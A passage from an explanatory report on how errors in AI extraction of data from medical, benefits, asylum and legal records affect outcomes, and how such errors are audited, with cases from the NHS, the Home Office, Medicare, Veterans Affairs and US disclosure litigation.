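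Errors affect a total more when they all go in the same direction. An insurer might have 1,000 open claims like Brandt's, each paying $3,200 a month for a monthly total of $3.2 million, and the model might misread 1% of them. If each of the ten errors is $100 too high or too low at random, they largely cancel, and the total typically moves by about $300. If the model adds a zero to each of the ten benefits, the total rises by $288,000, or 9%. A model that regularly stops before the end of a long bill will understate costs every time, and adding more claims won't average that out.

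In a registry of a rare disease, even a low error rate can make many of the entries false. Suppose 500 of 100,000 patients have the disease, and a model reading their charts is right 99.5% of the time, both for patients who have it and for those who don't. The model correctly records the disease in about 498 of the 500, but it also records it in about 498 of the 99,500 patients who don't have it, so half the registry's entries are false.

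A researcher might be able to correct the count by checking a sample of the entries. The consequences for the patients wrongly included depend on who else uses the data.

### A diagnosis copied from record to record

In 2025 a London man in his mid-twenties who didn't have diabetes was invited to diabetic eye screening. The false diagnosis had entered his GP record in a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that reads incoming documents and suggests codes and a summary for staff to review. Nolan (2025) reviewed the records for the Fortune magazine article *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*.

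The summary appeared around the time the man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it didn't mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain, shortness of breath and probable angina from coronary artery disease. It also listed a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, and medicines with their doses. The summary gave the letter's source as "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, Health City.

These errors go well beyond mistaking one date or word for another. The address looks like filler text from a sample letter, which suggests that the model invented the content or drew on something other than the man's letter. Nolan's report doesn't establish which.

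Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, said the member of staff responsible for summarising documents had spotted the mistake in the summary and started to correct it, but was then distracted and saved the uncorrected version. Noble called this a one-off human error and said a person must review every document before the practice files it.

That explanation is plausible, but it attributes much of the failure to the last click. The reviewer caught the error, which is the step people usually worry about, but the false diagnosis still went into the record. An NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Software could make this slip less likely, for instance by blocking the original from being filed once someone has begun to edit it.

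The diagnosis then probably went to the screening programme routinely. Nolan presumes that the invitation came from the false summary, though nobody has published a record of the data transfer that would confirm this. Anyone who read the full entry would have questioned "Health City", but a programme that invites people with diabetes needs only the diagnosis, which looked ordinary by itself.

At first, the man thought the letter was an administrative error. The next day, at a blood test he had already booked, the nurse questioned the diagnosis. They looked through his history together and found the AI summaries. He later requested his full records and traced the diabetes diagnosis to an entry marked as "generated by Annie AI". Without that label, he might not have been able to tell where the diagnosis came from.

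He suffered little more than a worrying evening and having to investigate his own record. Nolan doesn't report whether the practice removed the entry or told the screening programme, and Anima Health did not respond to questions. The NHS worker pointed out that older patients or those who read less well might not have realised anything was wrong.

The same entry could have done more damage if the man had applied for life insurance and the insurer's software had read his GP record. The software would have extracted "type 2 diabetes" correctly. An auditor who compared the value with its source would have marked it correct, and grounding would have pointed a reviewer to the false line. Once an error enters a record that others trust, every accurate extraction repeats it. To correct it, someone has to find the original entry and then everyone who copied it.

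### Asylum interviews

Unlike the man in London, who could read his own record, people who apply for asylum in Britain can't see the AI summary of their interview. The interview transcripts can exceed 50 pages, and the caseworker who decides the claim has to find the relevant facts in them. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilot of Asylum Case Summarisation, a tool that extracts and condenses information from the transcript.

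Technical specialists checked every summary before the pilot used it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. Caseworkers with a summary spent an average of 23 minutes less going through transcripts, a reduction of 32%. Reviewers examined a sample of decisions and found about the same proportion to be sound whether or not the caseworker had a summary. The Home Office concluded that the tool hadn't affected the quality of decisions.

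This conclusion is weaker than it seems, because the specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to mislead. The pilot tested how caseworkers use checked summaries, not how they would have decided with the 9% that the specialists removed. In interviews, caseworkers said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but there were only 11 interviews, and people may not notice such an influence.

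The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered that survey, so that is about six caseworkers. Some users complained that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple. Without them, a caseworker who doubts a sentence has to search the transcript for its source.

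In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) said the tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, when an MP asked about error rates, Norris had cited only the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%. The ministry's main safeguard is that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide, and its quality checks assess whether they considered every document.

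Specialists have checked only a small sample of summaries since the launch. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that they examined 203 live summaries, passed 139 and failed 45, or 22%. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of these failed again. If all 56 came from the original 203, about 15% failed both times, still a higher rate than in the pilot.

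The two rates aren't strictly comparable. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. In the live checks, a summary fails if it is factually inconsistent with the interview or useless for getting to know the case. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a poor score can't fail the summary. The live figure may therefore leave out some of the errors that matter most to a claimant, such as an overlooked threat or arrest.

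Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* puts the share of summaries checked between April and July at 0.3%. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but its information comes from ministers' answers and letters and official responses to information requests. The true number of summaries is not public, but Illingworth arrives at about the same share by assuming one summary for each of the roughly 17,500 cases the Home Office handles in a month.

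Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth rightly observes that voluntary reporting always misses many faults. But if around 15% of the summaries are faulty, there would be thousands of bad ones, and seven reports is still very few. Either caseworkers seldom notice the faults, or they notice them and don't report them.

Claimants could spot errors more easily, because they know what they said. They can correct the interview record, but the Home Office doesn't tell them about the summary or show it to them. If the summary omits an important fact, the claimant's best chance of discovering the omission is to notice that a refusal letter doesn't mention that fact.

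Responding to criticism, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED in October 2026 that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI only to navigate interviews and policy documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspector, who had earlier found one tool's effectiveness and reliability to be "varied", has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing what to inspect next year.

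It matters how caseworkers save those 23 minutes. Illingworth argues that a summary saves time on a transcript only to the extent that caseworkers read it instead of the transcript. That may be too strong, because caseworkers often return to a case after a gap, and a summary could spare them from rereading a transcript they have already read. The pilot recorded how long people took but not which pages they read, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

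None of this identifies a claimant who lost a case because of a faulty summary. In the nearest reported case, the Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, citing an official note that described their return as safe. Betty de G. (2026) reported in *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* that a senior judge found the note had probably never existed. The case involved an invented source, not a misread interview, and the problem came to light because a judge looked into the note itself.

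### Medicare's prior authorization pilot

Patients in six American states have complained of errors and delays under a new AI-supported Medicare approval programme, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), but it is harder to tell whether misread records are to blame. Medicare, the federal insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, had traditionally paid for most care without prior authorization. In January 2026 it began to require authorization under WISeR for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

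Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma. For several years he had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for an injection in his spine. In February he made the trip and learned that he now needed approval first. He got the injection about a month later on a second trip, and the two trips took ten hours of driving. The clinic then asked him to come in again to fill out a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone.

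Curry lost time because Medicare had introduced a new requirement and his clinic wanted more paperwork. His account involves no misread value, and software that read every record perfectly would not have spared him the wasted trip. Federal health officials defend prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, and the programme also aims to protect patients from unsafe or unnecessary care. These are reasons to require approval, but they do not address how accurately anyone reads the records.

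If Medicare refused a patient like Curry for lack of proof that earlier injections had helped, the clinic might never have sent the relevant note, or the software might have missed it. Or the software might have extracted the note correctly, and a reviewer might have judged it too vague. In each case, the patient and the doctor would see the same refusal and more paperwork might well reverse it, so a successful resubmission wouldn't reveal the cause.

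Someone with access to the files could find the cause of refusals by sampling them and checking the pages that the clinics originally sent. If the proof isn't there, the fault lies with the paperwork or with the demand for proof. If the proof is on the page but missing from the extracted data, the page was misread. If it appears in both, the refusal was a reviewer's decision.

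## Error audits of extracted data

An error audit estimates how often extraction goes wrong by checking a sample of files against the original documents. An insurer's staff, for example, draw a sample of processed claims, work out the correct values from the documents, count and classify the differences, and report an error rate with a margin of uncertainty. Their choices during the audit can change the reported error rate by more than the difference between a good system and a poor one.

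### What to count

Auditors first have to choose whether to count wrong fields, documents with an error, or records with an error, where a record is everything extracted for one claim or patient. The error rate per field suits comparisons between two systems, or between types of field such as dates and amounts. Auditors need the rate per record to estimate how many people the errors affect.

Audits need to assess blank fields separately because a single accuracy rate can hide missed values. If 95% of claimants have had no earlier back treatment, a system that always returns null for that field is 95% accurate but misses every claimant who was treated. Auditors can reveal such failures by reporting two accuracy rates for each field, one for documents that contain a value and one for documents that don't.

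Auditors also need to start from the source page and list what the record should contain, or they will miss omissions such as Brandt's physiotherapy. Lawyers do something similar with an elusion test, which samples the documents a search has discarded.

### How many fields to check

If auditors check 300 fields, each from a different claim, and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. With an error rate of p, the chance of drawing 300 correct fields is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. For any sample without errors, dividing three by the number of fields gives roughly the 95% upper bound on the error rate, so a bound of 0.5% requires about 600 fields.

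The upper bound on the rate of major errors depends on whether we count values or patients. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* (2026), Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues report that Microsoft Copilot matched human readers on 72 of 78 pain scores and 49 of 52 improvement scores from the notes of 26 arthritis patients. The nine differences were all small, so none of the 130 values had a major error, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3% of values. But because there were only 26 patients, as many as 11% of patients could have a major error in their data. The result is encouraging, but the study is too small to support using the values unchecked.

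In practice, 300 fields usually come from far fewer than 300 claims, because opening a new file takes longer than checking another field in the same one. Errors in a file tend to occur together, so extra fields from that file add less information than fields from new files would. The *design effect* measures this loss. If auditors check m fields in each file, and r is the correlation between errors in the same file, the design effect is

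1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of fields by the design effect gives the number of independent fields that would be equally informative. The correlation r is 0 if an error in one field doesn't make other errors in the same file more likely, and 1 if the fields in each file are either all right or all wrong.

In the earlier example, one file in ten is a bad fax with 10% of its fields wrong and the other nine are perfect, so r is 1/11, or about 0.09. If auditors check 12 fields in each of 25 files, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 1/11 = 2. Their 300 fields give only as much information as 150 independent ones, and if they find no errors, the upper bound is near 2% instead of 1%. Checking all 40 fields in eight files would be worse, because the design effect would be about 4.5 and there is a 43% chance that none of the eight files would be a bad fax.

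Auditors can't measure how errors cluster in a sample that has none, so they have to take r from earlier audits or assume a value. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough estimate. It covers three AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from what doctors and patients say. The audit collected 5,898 possible errors from 142 consultations, about 42 per consultation, and confirmed 10.5% of them. The 95% interval is 9.7% to 11.3% if the possible errors are treated as independent, and 8.9% to 12.1% after allowing for clustering. The wider interval implies a design effect of about four and an r of about 0.08. However, scribes work from speech, and errors in scanned claims may cluster more.

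### Rare and serious errors

A random sample is a poor way to find errors that are rare but very harmful. If the software extracts the wrong policy start date from one claim in 1,000, a random sample of 300 claims has a 74% chance of containing no such error. Auditors would need to check about 3,000 claims for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Auditors can do better by sampling more heavily where such errors are likely. Wrong start dates mostly come from policy schedules with several columns, and they matter most when the injury happened close to the start of cover. Suppose 0.1% of all claims contain this error, and claims with these features make up 5% of the total but contain 80% of the errors. The error rate among them is then 1.6%, so a sample of 300 would be expected to contain about five errors and would have a 99% chance of containing at least one. The auditors still need a smaller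 random sample of the other claims, partly because they may be wrong about where the errors are.

A targeted sample overstates the overall error rate unless auditors weight the results. In this example, they would multiply the 1.6% by the 5% of claims it applies to, then add the contribution from the other 95%.

### Errors in the reference standard

People usually produce the reference standard for an audit. Often, two people read each document independently, without seeing the model's output, and then resolve their differences. Schwartz and colleagues did this, and Copilot still found a pain score that the readers had initially missed.

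Human error rates vary widely with the material and the definition of an error. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* (2012) reports six errors in 1,100 values (0.5%) when staff used double entry to record lung-function results. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, a 2016 trial protocol, cites an estimate of about 30% for single readers extracting data from research articles. That estimate counted any small discrepancy as an error.

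Routine data can contain enough errors to distort an audit. At a hospital in Tübingen, Germany, staff had copied data on prostate cancer patients from medical notes into a research database. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a small 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, could extract the same 61 fields. A medical physicist checked the staff's entries for the ten patients in the test set and found that about 7.5% needed correction. Even a perfect model would have scored only about 92.5% against the uncorrected data.

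The model's output didn't match the corrected data in about 16% of cases, roughly twice the staff's error rate of 7.5%, which includes fields they had wrongly left blank. The model gave a different specific value in 8.6% of cases, but that figure isn't comparable with the staff's rate because it leaves out the model's omissions and the values it added to empty fields. The rates are imprecise because they come from only ten patients.

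Nobody had fully checked the database entries for the other 90 patients, and auditors who trusted those entries would have misjudged the model. For 24 of these patients, the model returned a date for the initial assessment of how well the patient coped with daily life, but the database had none. An automatic comparison would have counted all 24 dates as invented. The researchers checked the notes and found the date for 23 of the patients. The model had the right date for 14 patients and a wrong one for the other ten, so neither the database nor the model was reliable.

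One way to correct a reference standard is to recheck the cases where it disagrees with the model. For *Core open science practices in major medical journals* (2026), Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues had students read 303 journal articles in duplicate, with an expert settling their disagreements. For three items, the expert then rechecked every case where a model had given a different answer. This is efficient, but on a yes-or-no question it can only raise the model's score, because each correction reclassifies a model error as a correct answer. Errors that the humans and the model share go undetected. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would show how common these shared errors are.

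### A model compared with physicians

*Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious of these comparisons. It covers 3,100 breast cancer records from five South Korean hospitals. Physicians extracted the data for 1,366 of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for the other 1,734. Four breast surgeons then checked 18 fields for 50 patients in each group. They found no errors in the physicians' 900 values and 83 in the model's 900, an accuracy of 90.8% for the model.

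The researchers had set 90% as the acceptable level, but the result doesn't show that the model reached it. Even if all 900 values were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 89% to 93%. Because 18 values came from each patient, the real interval is probably wider.

The gap between the model and the physicians is also hard to interpret, because the two groups contained different patients and because the surgeons checked the physicians' values against the full hospital record but the model's values only against the extract it had received. If the extract lacked a test result, the model's blank counted as correct.

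The physicians' perfect score is surprising too. Lymph node results were missing for 21.5% of their patients but only 8.8% of the model's. Unless the patients' records differed a lot, the physicians had probably overlooked some results, and a check of 50 patients should have found a few of them. The surgeons may have accepted blanks too readily.

The 90.8% average also obscures the model's poor results for patients who had had more than one operation. Of the 1,734 patients, 260 were in this group, and the model combined the information correctly for only 138 of them. A hospital that relied on the average would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy for these patients, which is a good reason to sample complicated records separately.

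Physicians spent about 1,025 hours on manual review and 96 hours working with the model, a reduction of 91%. But the manual reviewers recorded 89 variables for each patient and the model only 31, so the reduction in time per value was closer to 80%.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Two auditors with the same sample and documents can report very different error rates, because they have to decide which differences matter. Nachbar and colleagues, for example, also counted how many wrong dates were within 14 days of the correct date, a margin they considered clinically acceptable. That margin may be reasonable for a date of diagnosis in cancer research, but a 14-day error in Brandt's last day of work would change the insurer's payment by about $1,500.

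Fox and colleagues measured how much such rules can change a result. They had AI models review 1,295 possible errors in 115 of their scribes' notes under different instructions. The stricter instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so, while the looser one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
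|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction, with the same notes and the same model, raised the share of notes with an error from 28% to 97%. Changing the model while keeping the stricter instruction doubled the rate. These percentages don't carry over to document extraction, since the scribes worked from consultations, many of them with actors. The effect of the instruction probably does carry over, at least for fields that need some interpretation, whereas a policy number leaves less room for argument.

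Neither end of the range is the true rate. Two doctors examined 13 possible errors that the stricter review had rejected and thought all of them were genuine, which suggests that 28% is too low. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in total, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

The rules also affect which kinds of error an audit finds. In the full set of notes, the stricter review confirmed 32% of the suspected errors in doses and measurements but only 6% of the suspected omissions. An omission is harder to prove than a wrong dose because the reviewer must judge what the note should have contained. Omissions made up 23% of the confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier scribe audits that used human reviewers. An insurer that counts only indisputable errors may therefore conclude that its system rarely omits anything.

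An error audit needs to define what counts as one error. Fox and colleagues confirmed 618 findings, but by their main estimate these represented only about 265 distinct errors, because several searches had often found the same mistake. They avoided this double counting in their headline figure by counting notes with at least one error, which made up 31% of all 565 notes.

Insurers can make severity grades less open to argument by rerunning the claim with the corrected value and checking whether the outcome changes. An error that causes a claim to be wrongly refused or paid belongs in the most serious class, one that changes only the amount can be graded by its cost, and one that changes nothing goes in the lowest class. Errors in the lowest class are still worth counting, because a similar error, such as a wrong date, may change the outcome of another claim.

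### Audits of live systems at Veterans Affairs

The most detailed public audits of live systems come from the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG). Its 2026 review of the automated processing of survivors' claims shows why audits should classify errors by severity. Inspectors examined 160 decisions that granted benefits. All 160 broke a rule about listing the evidence, 145 had letters that left out findings in the survivor's favour, and 134 had an internal code sheet in the wrong order. Only nine had an error that affected the payment.

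WFDD's public radio report *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) gave a very different impression, but in most cases the evidence supported the benefit. Some of the other defects, such as code sheet entries listed in the wrong order, did not ruin a claim. Others mattered more because they involved findings in a survivor's favour, which bind later decision-makers and which the survivor may need to rely on.

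The inspectors took half their sample from claims involving high blood pressure, which early tests suggested were riskier, although these made up only about 12% of the decisions. Each sampled decision from that group therefore represented about 12 decisions, and each of the others about 90. After weighting, the nine payment errors found gave an estimate of 418 errors among roughly 8,100 decisions, or about 5%, with a 90% interval of 124 to 713 errors. One more error among the other claims would have raised the estimate by about 90.

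Because the estimate was imprecise, the inspectors reported only the lower limits, "at least 2 percent" of decisions and $2.7 million in improper payments. Their central estimate of the payments was $6.7 million. The lower limit is a cautious basis for an accusation, but it can mislead anyone deciding whether the system is safe to use, who should give more weight to the upper limit of nearly 9% of decisions.

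The audit doesn't provide an error rate for extraction because the published figures don't separate misread forms from faulty rules. The payment errors included wrong start dates and benefits granted for conditions unrelated to military service. The VA's own checklist covered whether the software had extracted data incorrectly, but it left out many of the legal requirements that the inspectors tested. A thorough audit would check both extraction and legal requirements, and record which step caused each error.

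Small samples can work well when software repeats the same mistake every time. The inspectors reviewed only 20 more decisions, from autumn 2025, to confirm that similar defects persisted. Small samples may become less effective because, according to Thomas, the VA expects generative AI to handle document intake and preliminary decisions. A generative model's errors are likely to vary more from file to file, so inspectors could easily miss them in a sample of 20.

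An earlier review, VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023), looked more directly at extraction. It covers a tool that collected blood pressure readings and medicines from treatment records and put them on a summary sheet. Inspectors checked 60 of 183 claims and found missing and inaccurate readings, missing medicines, and readings without important context, such as an emergency room visit. About 37% of the sheets in their first batch of 30 were deficient, as were 57% in their second.

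They also found that 16 of the 60 decisions were wrong. They attributed these errors mainly to guidance that departed from the VA's claims manual, so perfect sheets would not have prevented all of them. Staff were also supposed to review all the evidence themselves, so they could still reach the right decision when a sheet was deficient.

The VA's own reviewers had examined 167 of the 183 claims, nearly three times as many as the inspectors, and reported 100% accuracy for sheets that the inspectors found deficient. A contractor later found deficiencies on every sheet it examined. The VA's leaders couldn't explain why their reviewers had missed the problems, though one suggested that the staff lacked expertise in automation.

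The VA's routine quality checks provided even less protection. They covered decisions on only three of the 183 claims and found no errors. By the calculation used earlier, three correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to 63%. If the true rate was the 27% that the inspectors found, a random sample of three decisions would contain no errors about 39% of the time.

### What insurers publish

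Private insurers have published much less. Fullerton Health is unusual in having published accuracy figures from real claims, in Singapore and Vietnam. John Hancock's researchers used synthetic forms, so their results don't measure how often the company misreads its customers' documents. Without published audits, outsiders can't tell whether insurers check for errors or how many they find.

The actuarial prototype by Lieberthal and colleagues is one of the few published attempts to validate extraction for insurance, and it too used synthetic claims. Two pharmacists rated its output on 20 claims and gave average scores of 4.01 and 4.22 out of five. Their agreement beyond chance was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement.

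The pharmacists scored reasoning, safety and ethics as well as accuracy, so their average of four out of five doesn't mean that 80% of the fields were correct. They could give a correct value a low score if its justification was weak. About 60% of their large disagreements concerned neighbouring severity categories, such as moderate and major. The ratings are some evidence that the output looked sensible to clinicians, but an insurer couldn't use them to estimate how many claims would contain a wrong date or amount.

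Lieberthal and colleagues recommend that organisations validate such a tool on their own claims before using it, because real files contain bad scans, abbreviations and odd layouts that synthetic ones may lack. Insurers that do this could then give outsiders the figures they need by publishing the error rate for each type of field, with the sample size and counting rules, without disclosing anything about an individual claimant.

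## Testing machine reading of legal documents

Insurers can keep their error rates private, but a party to a lawsuit may have to defend its document search before a judge. In disclosure review, each side searches its own files and hands over what it finds. The receiving side can spot irrelevant documents but can't tell what is missing. The searching side also has little reason to look hard, since the most relevant documents may damage its case. Lawyers and judges have therefore spent decades arguing about how to test whether a search is complete.

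### Recall and elusion

In disclosure review, precision is the share of documents marked relevant that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found. The opposing party cares most about recall, but measuring it directly requires reading the whole collection. Lawyers instead read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate *elusion*, the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

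Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents and its software marks 200,000 of them as relevant, with a precision of 80%. The software has therefore found 160,000 relevant documents. Lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 from the other 800,000 and find 15 that are relevant. Elusion is 1%, so the software missed about 8,000 documents, and recall is

160,000 / (160,000 + 8,000) ≈ 95%

This estimate depends on 15 documents, and another sample might easily have contained 10 or 20. The 95% interval for elusion runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%, which means between 4,500 and 13,200 missed documents and a recall of 92% to 97%. The calculation treats precision as exact, but an error of a few points would hardly change the result.

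The interval is this narrow only because so much of the collection is relevant. If the software had marked 20,000 documents instead, with the same precision and the same 15 relevant documents in the sample of discards, the result would be much worse and much less certain:

| Marked relevant | Relevant documents found | Elusion | Estimated missed | Recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
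| 200,000 | 160,000 | 1% | 8,000 | 95% | 92% to 97% |
| 20,000 | 16,000 | 1% | 9,800 | 62% | 50% to 74% |

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, points out that an elusion of 1% does not mean a recall of 99%, though it is commonly read that way. It also explains that the 385 documents lawyers often say are enough to estimate recall to within five percentage points must all be relevant documents. In the second collection, where about 2.6% of documents are relevant, a random sample would need nearly 15,000 documents to contain that many.

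### From keyword search to technology-assisted review

Lawyers used to judge whether a search was complete largely by their own confidence, which turned out to be a poor guide. Blair and Maron, in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), studied keyword searches of about 350,000 pages from a legal case. The searchers knew the case well and believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. They were probably confident because they could see that most of the documents they retrieved were relevant (high precision), but not how many relevant documents they had missed (low recall).

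*Technology-assisted review* (TAR) replaced much of this searching. Lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from those decisions to rank the rest. In the older version, the training stops before the main review begins. Continuous active learning, the newer version, keeps learning from each decision and moves the documents most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue.

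The best-known evidence for TAR is Grossman and Cormack's *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011), which compared two teams using TAR with human reviewers on emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Over five requests, the two teams found an average of 77% of the relevant documents, with an average precision of 85%, and people read no more than 4.1% of the collection for any request. The human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents.

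The comparison may have favoured the technology somewhat, because Cormack had helped build one of the two systems and the teams could appeal to a senior lawyer when they disagreed with the reviewers. The senior lawyer's decision then counted as correct. TAR still involved human reading, and in Cormack's team a person read every document that went into the final set.

In 2012, Judge Andrew Peck became the first American judge to approve technology-assisted review (TAR), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. He relied on the quality checks that the searching party had planned. Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he called it "black letter law" that courts would permit the method (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, 2026).

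### Language models against human reviewers

Lawyers don't need to mark training documents for a language model, because they can describe in a prompt what counts as relevant. *Beyond the Bar*, an early study of GPT-4 in a live legal matter, compared the prompt to the written protocol, sometimes dozens of pages long, that senior lawyers prepare for human reviewers.

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two products from Relativity, which sells review software. One was aiR, which uses a language model, and the other was an active-learning tool. Both were used on 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Cameron writes in *Gen AI TAR* that a 24-person team reviewed the documents with the active-learning tool. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 relevant. By the expert's judgment, aiR found 88% of the relevant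 documents and the human team found 64%.

Although these figures suggest that the language model was far better, Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the two reviews involved different tasks. In the active-learning review, a document counted as found only if a contract lawyer also marked it relevant, whereas nobody could veto aiR's choices. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no software could have achieved a recall much above 66% with them making the final decision. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, presents the figures on Relativity's own website as the results of an independent study.

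Cormack and Grossman therefore calculated recall for both products with and without the contract lawyers' veto:

| Product | Recall with the veto | Recall without the veto |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 59.5% | 88% |
| Active learning | 64% | 97% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the active-learning tool sent the reviewers 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. Handing over all of them would have given a precision of about 9%, whereas aiR selected about 10,000 documents with a precision of 29%. Without reviewers to reject irrelevant documents, aiR was the more useful of the two products.

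Cormack and Grossman also tested an older machine-learning method of their own, trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, and it performed about as well as aiR. They have an interest in that result, though Redgrave gave them the data. The study covers only one case and one set of prompts, which Redgrave keeps confidential. The opioid litigation is also so well known that a language model may have learned about it in training, an advantage it wouldn't have in an obscure dispute.

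The human reviewers' disagreement with the expert is probably the more important finding. Overlap, one measure of agreement, is the number of documents that both reviewers mark relevant divided by the number that at least one marks relevant. The expert's overlap was 0.32 with the contract lawyers and 0.42 with aiR on its stricter setting. In an earlier study, an archivist who judged the same documents twice had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.81 with his own first judgments. Some of the difference between the contract lawyers and aiR may be chance, because the sample contained so few relevant documents. But a human reader is clearly an unreliable reference standard for relevance, and recall for both products might have been noticeably different with another expert.

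### What the other side may see

The leading court decision on language models in disclosure review is *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California. LinkedIn used 25 sets of search terms to narrow its files to 204,444 documents, then used the generative AI tool aiR to identify the relevant ones. People checked samples from each category. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls the ruling the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance, though "accept" is a little strong because the plaintiffs never challenged that part of LinkedIn's plan and Judge Laurel Beeler didn't have to rule on it.

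The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rates and the number of people checking the output. Beeler refused on 30 June 2026. The protocol governing disclosure in the case required LinkedIn to reveal only that it was using such technology, and the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific deficiency in the documents they received.

ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* observes that only LinkedIn has the discarded documents. The plaintiffs must therefore find a gap before they can see the figures that would reveal one. They can look for missing replies in email threads or compare LinkedIn's documents with those from other sources, but these methods work poorly when every copy of a document is in LinkedIn's files.

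Two days later, a court in the same district let the Federal Trade Commission see more of Uber's review, which used older TAR. The commission had objected to the scope of what Uber was handing over. Berman and colleagues report that the court ordered Uber to provide a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had marked irrelevant. In another 2025 case, the court let Uber check samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity and dispute their relevance decisions, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

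Parties can also agree to disclose much more than a court would require. In *James v. Cerebras*, authors are suing the chip company Cerebras for allegedly training language models on pirated books. The parties' protocol, which a judge approved in July 2026, requires a party that reviews documents with AI to disclose every prompt and to send any changes within three business days. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) also describes the required test, which samples the discards at a 95% confidence level with a margin of error of two percentage points. The elusion rate should not exceed 3%. People must confirm any decision that a document is privileged, and the lawyers remain responsible for the result.

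In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, a podcast for litigators, Twigger said she would never have agreed to these terms. She guesses that Cerebras's lawyers wanted to avoid a series of expensive disputes. Their firm also defends OpenAI in similar copyright cases, where, she said, OpenAI lost most of its fights to keep such information private.

Most lawyers would resist handing over their prompts, because a prompt may show how they understand the case. American law generally protects such "work product", the material that lawyers prepare for litigation. Lawyers' prompts get the strongest protection and those of clients and experts get less, according to Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026). In May 2026 a court in Connecticut ruled that Shell could investigate how an opposing expert had used generative AI to narrow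 a set of documents. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* explains that the court treated the narrowing as part of the expert's method. Berman and colleagues regard the legal status of prompts in document review as unsettled.

The other side would usually learn more from a sample of the discarded documents than from the prompts. A prompt can show that the lawyers defined relevance too narrowly, but not whether the model applied the definition correctly. The sample would show both problems while revealing less about the lawyers' strategy. Its main drawback is that the searching party has to show its opponent irrelevant documents, some of them confidential.

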